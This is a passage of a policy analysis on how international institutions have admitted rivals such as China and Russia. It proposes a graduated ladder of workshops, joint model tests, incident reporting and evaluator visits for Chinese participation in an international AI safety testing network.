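Export controls are the case that least fits the idea that narrow rules improve compliance. The missile group's main threshold, a payload and a range, is about as narrow as a rule can be, yet Chinese firms went on supplying missile programmes. China has a better record on nuclear exports, although that subject is no narrower. Narrow rules probably help reviewers more than they improve compliance. Because the rules were narrow, American officials could say exactly which reactors at Chashma they considered inconsistent with China's promises, but China built the reactors anyway.

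Governments can also join narrow bodies on subjects they don't mind and avoid the rest. Some of the good record of narrow institutions therefore reflects the choice of subject.

### The entrant's own interest

Self-interest explains more of the table than any other factor, including which topics China chose at the OECD and why its record is better on nuclear exports than on missiles.

Explaining a government's actions by its interests can become circular, since anything it does can be called its interest. It is more useful to ask what the government would have wanted without the institution. By that standard, the FATF case fits the explanation worst. China was a member for almost 14 years before it made self-laundering a crime. Foreign evaluators had criticised the gap from the start, though domestic campaigns may also have helped to close it.

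Contact with foreigners might also change what officials want. In *Social States*, Johnston (2007) looks for this effect in China's diplomacy between 1980 and 2000. He focuses on security institutions, where theories based on power predict it least, and on cooperation that threats and payments cannot explain. He distinguishes three processes: copying a group's routines, complying for the sake of status, and being persuaded.

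Johnston found some evidence of each. China signed the nuclear test ban treaty partly out of concern for its image, although the treaty constrained its small arsenal more than the American or Russian one. Chinese diplomats who worked with the ASEAN Regional Forum, an Asian security dialogue, came to argue at home for the kind of multilateral talks that China had distrusted. But they were a small group of specialists, and their influence over the armed forces or the party leadership is much less clear. Ministries may also have sent the officials who were already most open to such work.

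A later article, *Contesting within order*, concluded that China had mastered the practices of international institutions, including how to use their bureaucracies for political ends. It had also absorbed pluralist norms, which let different kinds of state coexist, but had only partly absorbed the liberal norms that limit what a state may do at home. The table is consistent with this. China kept the Arctic Council's rules, which do not restrict how it governs at home, and used the consensus rule in the Nuclear Suppliers Group to resist India's entry. Chinese officials might learn an AI institution's procedures long before they accepted that foreigners should see the results of a failed test.

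### Who gets in, and in what order

The members also choose whom to admit, often for reasons other than the applicant's record. Davis and Pratt (2020), in *The forces of attraction*, studied 231 economic organisations from 1949 to 2014, leaving out those that admit any applicant. An alliance with the organisation's largest economy raised a state's probability of membership by 12 percentage points, after adjusting for trade, income, regime type and other differences.

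Davis and Pratt also sorted membership decisions by whether political alignment or trade ties explained them better, and alignment was the better explanation for 44%. They compared only these two explanations, so they had to assign even decisions with some other cause to one of them.

Political admissions change the selection problem. When members admit a state because it is a friend, its continued friendship is not evidence that the body had any effect. But those members are not picking the state most likely to keep the rules, so if it does keep them, good screening is a less convincing explanation, as Davis and Pratt point out.

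China is not allied with the United States, which is the largest member economy in every older case except the Council of Europe, where it is not a member. Alignment therefore explains China's exclusions better than its admissions. In *Who Joins the Club?*, Davis (2025) adds that rivals usually face more conditions and longer delays, and warns that members get little reform from an applicant that mainly wants status. That is a reason to doubt that a prestigious title alone would change how China tests AI.

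In *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations*, a reply to Davis's book on the subject, Carnegie (2024) argued that members can do more than admit a rival or keep it out. They can tighten confidentiality or do sensitive work in a smaller group, as like-minded members of the World Trade Organization did when they drafted proposals privately before sharing them with the full membership. Carnegie offered these as ideas for research and did not test whether they work.

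Carnegie also asked whether organisations that China creates follow the same pattern, since some research on its development bank suggests that China uses membership to reach countries with which it has weak ties. WAICO's early membership doesn't settle this, because it includes close partners such as Russia and Pakistan but also Brazil and Kenya.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the theoretical case for admitting states in sequence in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). In their model, the states that want the deepest cooperation start without the others and set demanding rules. They then admit other states, beginning with those that want the most cooperation. The rules end up stricter than if all the states had bargained together from the start.

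Suppose five states prefer rules of strictness 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and decide by majority vote. If all five start together, they settle on the middle preference, 6. If the three strictest start alone, they settle on 8. When the state at 4 joins, the rules stay at 8 because only two of the four members want to relax them. When the state at 2 joins, three of the five members want to relax the rules, so they fall to 6. If any change needs four votes out of five, the rules stay at 8.

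Starting small therefore protects strict rules only when newcomers can't vote them down. A consensus rule prevents that, but it also lets any newcomer block stricter rules. The model also depends on latecomers preferring strict rules to staying outside, and they could join WAICO instead. The Network started small, but it has set few rules that latecomers would have to accept.

### Suspension and return

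States seldom leave international organisations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 488 exits across 534 organisations since 1914. About 80% were withdrawals and the rest were suspensions. Roughly half of the states that withdrew later returned.

*Credible Commitments?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2019) found that organisations' members tend to shield geopolitically important states, especially those rich in oil, from suspension for retreating from democracy. Russia fits that description, but several organisations suspended or expelled it for invading Ukraine in 2022 rather than for retreating from democracy. *Outcasting the aggressor* calls the reaction almost unprecedented, with South Africa under apartheid the nearest parallel.

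Even then, the response varied. In *Explaining Variation in the Exclusion of Russia from International Organizations*, Burmester and von Borzyskowski examined more than 90 organisations in which Russia was a member or observer between 2014 and 2025. They found that members' preferences and the institution's authority together shaped when and how it excluded Russia. The FATF's suspension of Russia and the Arctic Council's improvised pause illustrate the role of institutional authority.

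*Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) reports that political risk firms are more likely to downgrade a state after it leaves an international organization, and that other states are less likely to sign treaties with it. Leaving does not cause all of this, since a coup that leads to a suspension would worry investors anyway.

Suspension can also drive a state out for good. After African regional bodies suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger over military coups, the three countries left the West African bloc and formed their own alliance. If suspended, China would not have to build an alternative, because it already hosts WAICO. Steininger (2021) found that concern for the population and civil society also made human rights bodies in Europe, Africa and the Americas reluctant to suspend or expel governments.

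### Trust without changed practice, and the reverse

China often changed its practice without members sharing much more with it or checking it much less. The FATF raised China's grades but kept evaluating it like any other member. China published missile export rules in 2002, but the missile group refused it membership in 2004. Chinese testers use British evaluation software, but the Network has given China no standing access to what its members share privately.

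None of the eight cases contains a good example of China's record leading members to verify its compliance less. The IAEA inspects very few Chinese sites, but for reasons unrelated to China's conduct.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Council of Europe both trusted a state before its practice had changed. The Group admitted China without a closed list of the Pakistani contracts it could still honour, and the Council admitted Russia on the expectation that it would change. Both decisions look too generous in hindsight. By contrast, the Council restored Russia's voting rights in 2019 as a concession under pressure, so that decision isn't evidence that anyone trusted the Russian government more.

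South Africa's return to the IAEA's Board is the only clear case in which trust grew and practice changed, but the country's move to democracy makes it hard to tell how much the inspections contributed. At the Arctic Council, neither trust nor practice changed much.

### What eight cases cannot settle

Selection affects some cases much more than others. It is worst for the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which admitted China after China's nuclear exports had improved, and for the OECD, where states choose their topics. It matters less at the FATF, where repeated criticism of specific gaps provides evidence without comparing members with outsiders. The Arctic Council admitted observers that had little to gain by misbehaving there, so their good conduct is weak evidence that its rules work.

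The Council of Europe screened least for compliance, admitting Russia even though its own experts had found the country unfit. Its record is useful evidence about early admission, but that evidence comes from one large state with unusual power to resist. The IAEA admits almost any state, but members choose how much inspection to accept beyond what the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. The Network provides a little evidence of what China does without membership, and WAICO has no results.

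Even without selection bias, eight cases are too few to tell the four explanations apart. Each explanation can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations, and eight cases can cover at most half of them. The cases also aren't independent, since China figures in seven and the war in Ukraine caused the break with Russia in four. All eight are institutions that dealt with non-democratic states and left a public record, which leaves out bodies that collapsed early or worked in private.

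The cases can still count against simple claims, such as the claim that close review is enough to change a member's conduct, but they can't show what caused a given change. That would take data like Kelley's, in which several governments faced the same demand but only some faced it as a condition of membership. No AI institution has yet set a condition that researchers could study in this way.

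## A ladder for frontier AI safety: steps, conditions and safeguards

Adan and colleagues proposed a participation ladder for the Network shortly before its first meeting in November 2024, when it had no secretariat or budget of its own. Their scheme has three tiers:

| Tier | Who qualifies | Rights | Duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core member | Countries with an AI safety institute or an equivalent | Vote, lead working groups, see all shared material | Take part in everything, host meetings, keep strong cybersecurity |
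| Associate | Countries whose safety work is new, or that core members hesitate to work with closely | Join working groups, see some shared material, sit in on decisions | Contribute to the groups and share relevant information |
| Observer | Other governments, international bodies, companies, universities, individuals | Join particular projects, see some material | Give expert advice |

A small secretariat would run the Network from day to day. Adan and colleagues expected the British and American institutes to hold permanent places in it, with perhaps one to three more places rotating among the other core members. China could offer its views from a lower tier but would have no place in the secretariat.

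One proposal for including China would make the Chinese state an associate, so that core members could work with it on selected subjects without having to engage it on others, such as human rights. Another would leave the government out and admit particular scientists or institutions as observers. Candidates included the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the industry ministry's research academy CAICT, and an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University. Washington would find an institution easier to accept than the Chinese government, but an institution cannot make commitments for Chinese regulators or companies.

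Adan and colleagues also suggested trying out newcomers in projects with a fixed end date. If the cooperation went badly, it would end with the project. This may be the most useful part of the proposal, because the newcomer's status would lapse without members having to vote to remove it.

Other parts are now out of date. The Chinese association, formed since then, fits neither option, because admitting it would look like admitting the state but would not bind any ministry. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from IAPS, the think tank that published the three-tier proposal, had recommended different Chinese bodies for different jobs, such as CAICT for evaluations and a committee of the national standards body for standards. That approach has held up better than the search for a single Chinese institute, although one of the recommended partners, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence,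 is now on the US Entity List.

The Network has also dropped "safety" from its name since Adan and colleagues proposed that core members show a strong commitment to AI safety. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* treats this as part of a wider American move from managing shared risks to competing over technology. Still, a network for measurement could reasonably judge newcomers by the quality of their measurements. Chinese evaluators can demonstrate that quality without anyone having to judge their government.

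American policy on including China is mixed. In May 2026 Chris Lehane of OpenAI suggested connecting the US institute with its foreign counterparts in a global body that would include China. But White House officials had earlier indicated they would reject global governance of AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In November EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the two governments were building their incident channel and also planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. If they do, they could be sharing methods directly before the Network offers China anything.

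### What rivals can share at low risk

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. American officials could explain the early versions without revealing weapon secrets, and both countries benefited from a lower risk of accidental escalation.

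Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use this example and then ask which AI safety work is similar. They consider four risks:

- The work might advance the most capable AI systems, including their dangerous abilities.
- It might help a rival more than it helps the country sharing it.
- It might expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure.
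- It might give a partner an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They apply these criteria to four areas of work:

| Area | Why rivals might share it | Main risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification: ways to check claims about AI systems | It mostly confirms what a developer has already claimed | Inspectors might see a data centre's security systems; a partner might build in a way to cheat |
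| Protocols: safety frameworks, incident standards | They write down what all parties already know | A state might steer the standards to its own advantage |
| Infrastructure: testing software, shared computers | Everyone can see and use the same tools | A partner might use the computers to build dangerous systems |
| Evaluations: tests of what models can do | Tests measure abilities and do not directly improve them | Elicitation techniques, tests on weapons or cyberattacks, access to models |

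Bucknall and colleagues judge that cooperation is easier on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not rule out the last two. These are expert judgements rather than measurements, and the paper does not weigh the benefits of each area. The researchers also work at European and North American institutions. A Chinese official might rank the risks differently and worry more about an inspector in a data centre than about losing a testing technique.

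The differences within each area matter more for a ladder. Developing a method to prove how much computing power a training run used need not reveal much, but using the method might require a visit to the data centre. Tests of whether a model invents facts or shows bias are fairly safe to share, but elicitation techniques are not. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks and which some developers now build into their systems.

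Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts information more finely, by asking whether it belongs to a company and whether a leak would help someone build or misuse powerful AI:

| Share by default | Decide case by case | Keep to trusted allies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lessons from running an institute; standards for testing and managing risk; testing software; definitions of an incident | Unfinished research; forecasts; detailed testing methods; test results after a model's release | Test results and access before release; model weights; detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

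Thurnherr was considering the Network's existing members, most of which are American allies. For China, much of what is in the middle column would belong in the right-hand column. The agreement between these studies is also weaker support than it looks, because Adan and colleagues adapted their list of low-risk information from Thurnherr's then unpublished work, and Thurnherr is one of Bucknall's co-authors.

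The Network's members have begun to set similar limits. The Canadian institute's article *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED) recommends that evaluators withhold dangerous content, ways around a model's safeguards, and some test questions. The questions could end up in the training data of later models, which could then score well without having the ability being tested. Evaluators can still describe how they built a secret dataset and publish made-up examples, so that others can judge the results.

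ISED also separates three audiences: the public, trusted actors such as governments and the Network's own members, and the developer of the model. A Chinese partner would start in the public group. A ladder could move it towards the trusted group one subject at a time, so that it might see unpublished tests of whether models invent facts but never those on biological weapons.

### An illustrative ladder for a Chinese evaluation body

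Suppose a Chinese body that tests models, similar to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants to work with the Network. The ladder in the table is an illustration that no institution has adopted. Each status lapses after a year unless the partners renew it.

| Step | Shared | Withheld | Evidence that earns the next step | Who decides on the next step | What triggers a step down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
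| 1. Public workshops | Published methods, definitions, open problems | Anything unpublished | A published test that others can rerun; mostly the same experts each time | The institutes willing to run a joint test | Repeated absence, or speakers who only recite policy |
| 2. Joint tests of open models | Software, settings, scores, some of the questions | Weapons content, elicitation techniques, the other questions | Two tests that others can reproduce, with poor results for Chinese models published too | The governments taking part | Leaked questions or altered results |
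| 3. Incident reports | What happened, the harm, the remedy, near misses | Unrepaired weaknesses, trade secrets, personal data | A year of prompt reports that survive outside checks | The governments and developers concerned | A concealed serious incident, or use of a report to attack someone |
| 4. Visits by foreign evaluators | Supervised questioning of a model, records of the host's own tests | Model weights, training methods, the visitors' most sensitive questions | A completed visit earns only a chance of another | The same parties, visit by visit | Refused access, or a model altered for the visit |

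The first step is a series of public workshops, and something close to it already exists. On 18 July 2026 the Chinese association held a workshop in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including members of British, American, Singaporean and South Korean delegations, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Researchers from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented their work on benchmarks and safety standards. But the event was closed, and the organisers announced no specific joint project afterwards. A public series would produce papers that experts who did not attend could check, and the Network would disclose almost nothing new, since it already publishes its general advice.

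**Joint tests.** In the second step, the partners would run the same tests on, for example, Kimi K3 and a comparable American open model. Governments have practical reasons to do this. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) notes that open models have stayed only a few months behind the closed frontier, where serious cybersecurity risks have already appeared. Yet MacCarthy's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) points out that the American government's voluntary review apparently excludes open models.

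The partners would need to agree on what counts as the same result. In an example from ISED, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If Chinese evaluators scored a model at 83% and British evaluators scored it at 87% on another 100 similar questions, they would have no reason to think their results disagreed. With 1,000 questions each, the same gap would be unlikely to arise by chance, so they would need to explain it.

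Joint tests can also show whether a partner keeps secrets. The Network might give the Chinese body 500 unpublished questions and withhold another 500 of equal difficulty. Suppose a later Chinese model scores 85% on the first set and 70% on the second. The standard error of that difference is about 2.6 percentage points, so chance would hardly ever produce a gap of 15. If other countries' models score about the same on both sets, somebody has probably leaked the questions. This check is a good screen because it hardly burdens an honest evaluator, although a dishonest one willing to wait could still behave well until it reached a more valuable step.

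Some Chinese experts favour a similar order. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, recommends starting with an exchange of methods and joint evaluations, then gradually exploring whether countries could recognise each other's results. Its contributors include people from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei, but it does not state the Chinese government's position. A good partner would also be unusual in the industry, since *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that Chinese developers acknowledge tests for dangerous capabilities but have not adopted them systematically.

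**Incident reports.** A testing body can't take the third step alone, because companies and regulators hold the information. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know most about testing models often lack authority and the officials with authority often can't evaluate a model. Institutes could therefore manage the first two steps, but governments would have to decide on the rest. Many governments also have little to exchange yet. Of the 24 countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed, only about a quarter had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

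A year without reports could mean that there were no incidents or that somebody hid them. Outsiders can roughly estimate the share of incidents a partner reports. Suppose the Chinese partner reports 20 incidents in a year, and foreign researchers independently discover 10, 7 of which the partner had already reported. That suggests it reports about 70% of incidents and that about 29 took place (20 / 0.7). The true share is probably lower, because a partner will be more willing to report incidents that others are likely to discover anyway. Members should give the most credit for reporting a serious failure that no outsider could have found.

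The last step would be visits by foreign evaluators, who would test a model before its release on the developer's own computers, without seeing its weights. Bucknall and colleagues mention the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent. It let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Visitors and hosts could agree beforehand on the tests, the level of access and the records that may leave the building.

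The visitors would also have secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need protection as well as developers, and that current methods provide too little of it. A developer that recorded the visitors' questions could train its model to pass them. Visitors should therefore use each unpublished question only once and not bring any dangerous ones. They would also need to know that the developer had shown them the real model. If the developer later released the model openly, they could ask a downloaded copy the same questions and look for large differences in the answers, though the developer might have made honest changes before release.

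When members move a partner down a step, they should close only the exchange that went wrong. If a partner leaked test questions, members would end the joint tests but keep the workshops, so experts could still meet, much as the FATF's regional body has continued to include Russia. Members should also state in advance the conditions for reopening an exchange, so that a partner can't bargain its way back as Russia did at the Council of Europe.

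### Leaks and political cover

The most common worry about such a ladder is that it would speed up Chinese AI. Thurnherr accepts that safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research, since work that makes a model safer also tends to make it more reliable. The US and China also don't trust each other. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe accusations of AI theft in the same month that the two governments discussed warning each other about incidents.

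The first two steps avoid most of this danger because they use open models and published methods. The capability extraction that Washington complains about happens through ordinary use of American systems and doesn't require an institute. Contact also brings information back to Washington. Former American officials told the South China Morning Post that talks give it insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

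This reply is weaker for the later steps. Experts who meet often will sometimes say more than the rules allow, and a list of forbidden subjects cannot prevent someone from hinting over dinner at which technique worked. Members could send people who have never handled the most sensitive techniques, but these people would be less useful evaluators.

Another objection is that cooperation would make Chinese censorship look respectable. IAPS found that CAICT's testing platform covers violent content and gender bias, but also "public order and morality". Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* describes China's review of models before release as a blend of safety, industrial strategy and political control. A Chinese regulator could present a joint test as foreign approval of the whole system.

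Members can limit joint work to named dangers, such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. They can publish exactly what they tested and refuse to issue certificates. They can't completely separate safety techniques from censorship techniques, since training that makes a model refuse to help with a nerve agent can also make it refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. But Chinese developers already know how to do that, so foreign evaluators would add little to censorship. The bigger problem is that joint work looks like approval, though members can partly control that through what they sign.

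### Status, vetoes and speed

China might refuse any status below full membership. In an earlier report for the World Internet Conference, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) criticise export controls and "technological blockades" and call for a system centred on the United Nations. China now also has WAICO, which it helped to found. According to the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, some policy circles in Washington see WAICO as an answer to Pax Silica. Each government therefore has reason to suspect the other's institutions.

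The Network could make its offer easier to accept by inviting institutions to join projects, without calling any country an observer state. Every newcomer, including India, should face the same steps. This might still fail, because Chinese officials could forbid a laboratory to accept an offer they would refuse for the state. Members would then learn little about China's intentions on AI safety, since its dislike of the status could alone explain the refusal.

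The danger of vetoes depends on the voting rule. CSIS found that the Network worked by default through consensus or opt-in projects. An eleventh member could block any decision made by consensus, but could only decline to join an opt-in project. The lower steps should therefore consist of opt-in projects and carry no vote on rules or new members.

If China ever became a core member, the Network could decide by a three-quarters majority. With eleven members, a decision would need nine votes, so China would need two allies to block it. The United States would also lose its veto, which would make the rule hard to adopt. CSIS also suggested giving more say to members that contribute more, but that would let China buy influence, since it could outspend most other members.

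The hardest objection to answer is that the ladder is too slow. If each step took a year, a Chinese body that began in January 2027 would host its first visit in 2030, after developers had released several more generations of models. Members could speed this up by letting the body advance when it completes the work for a step, rather than after a fixed time. Workshops and joint tests could begin together, and two consecutive three-month tests would bring the body to the incident-reporting step by July 2027. That step would still take about a year, because serious incidents have to happen before anyone can report them, so visits might begin in mid-2028.

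Even that may be too late for some of the dangers that worry AI researchers, and the ladder would not limit what anyone builds in the meantime. An urgent warning would have to go through the channel between the two governments. The pace of AI development is a reason to start the first two steps soon, since they require few resources, and to pursue any agreement on limits separately.

### A ladder that also binds the United States

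In the example, only the Chinese body has to prove anything. A reciprocal ladder would give American and Chinese institutions the same duties and move both up together. Chinese officials would find this easier to accept, and American officials would get access in return for what they gave.

More ambitious proposals also rely on reciprocity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out stages that begin with secure communication channels and voluntary disclosure and end with a formal agreement. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the two governments tell each other where their major AI data centres are and what their internal models can do. Each could then judge how close the other was to a catastrophically dangerous system, and both could build on the disclosures for later verification. However, governments are unlikely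 to start by disclosing locations after the bombing of inspected sites in Iran.

The United States would find some of the duties difficult. Its institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation and could not promise Chinese evaluators a visit to OpenAI or Anthropic. American developers would also have more to lose from visits if their closed models are ahead, so matching the number of visits would not make the exchange equal. It would be fairer for both countries to answer the same questions, such as whether the developer tested the model before release for its ability to help with biological weapons, who ran the tests, and what the developer changed afterwards.

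Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* proposes a stronger version, in which a neutral body sets standards on cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors test every model, whatever its origin. The United States could require sites where people download open models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, to check that foreign models have passed before hosting them. Access to these sites would then give China a modest version of the incentive that access to foreign banking markets gave it in the FATF. The incentive would be weaker because users could download the same models from Chinese sites. China would also see the requirement as a trade barrier unless American models faced the same tests.

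Reciprocity can also make a ladder fragile. Suppose two countries review each other's conduct every three months, and each review wrongly finds a breach 5% of the time. With eight reviews a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 34% in one year (1 − 0.95⁸) and 56% over two. If every alarm sent both countries back to the bottom, they would more likely than not end up there within two years even if neither cheated. The accused country should therefore have a chance to explain before the other responds, and the response should affect only the exchange in dispute.

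### The Gulf states and Russia

Adan and colleagues name the United Arab Emirates as another country outside the Network whose AI development is close to the frontier. Unlike China, the Gulf states depend on foreign chips, so their suppliers can set conditions that nobody could impose on China. A supplier could require visits to data centres and records of who uses them before delivering any chips. Visits could therefore be the first step in the Gulf, rather than the last as in the Chinese example.

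This leverage weakens once the chips have arrived, because they keep working whatever the buyer does. A supplier could keep more of it by delivering in stages, for instance four lots of 25,000 chips, each after a satisfactory check. The duties would also have to cover foreign companies that rent the data centres, since the most capable model there might not belong to the host country. The main weakness is that the US government holds this leverage, not the Network. The government could waive a safety condition in return for investment or diplomatic help, so the Network should publish its own requirements and apply them whether or not the chips have been delivered.

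Russia has much less to offer because it has no developer close to the frontier, and its war in Ukraine makes government cooperation very difficult. Russian experts do take part in Chinese-led work, and a Moscow institute contributed to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's report. The Network could let individual Russian scientists attend public workshops, and governments could keep a way to exchange emergency warnings. Members should say openly that they are refusing Russia the next step because of the war. If they gave technical reasons instead, Russian evaluators could meet the stated standard and still be refused. Russia also belongs to WAICO, so Network members should assume that anything they give a Chinese partner might reach Moscow.
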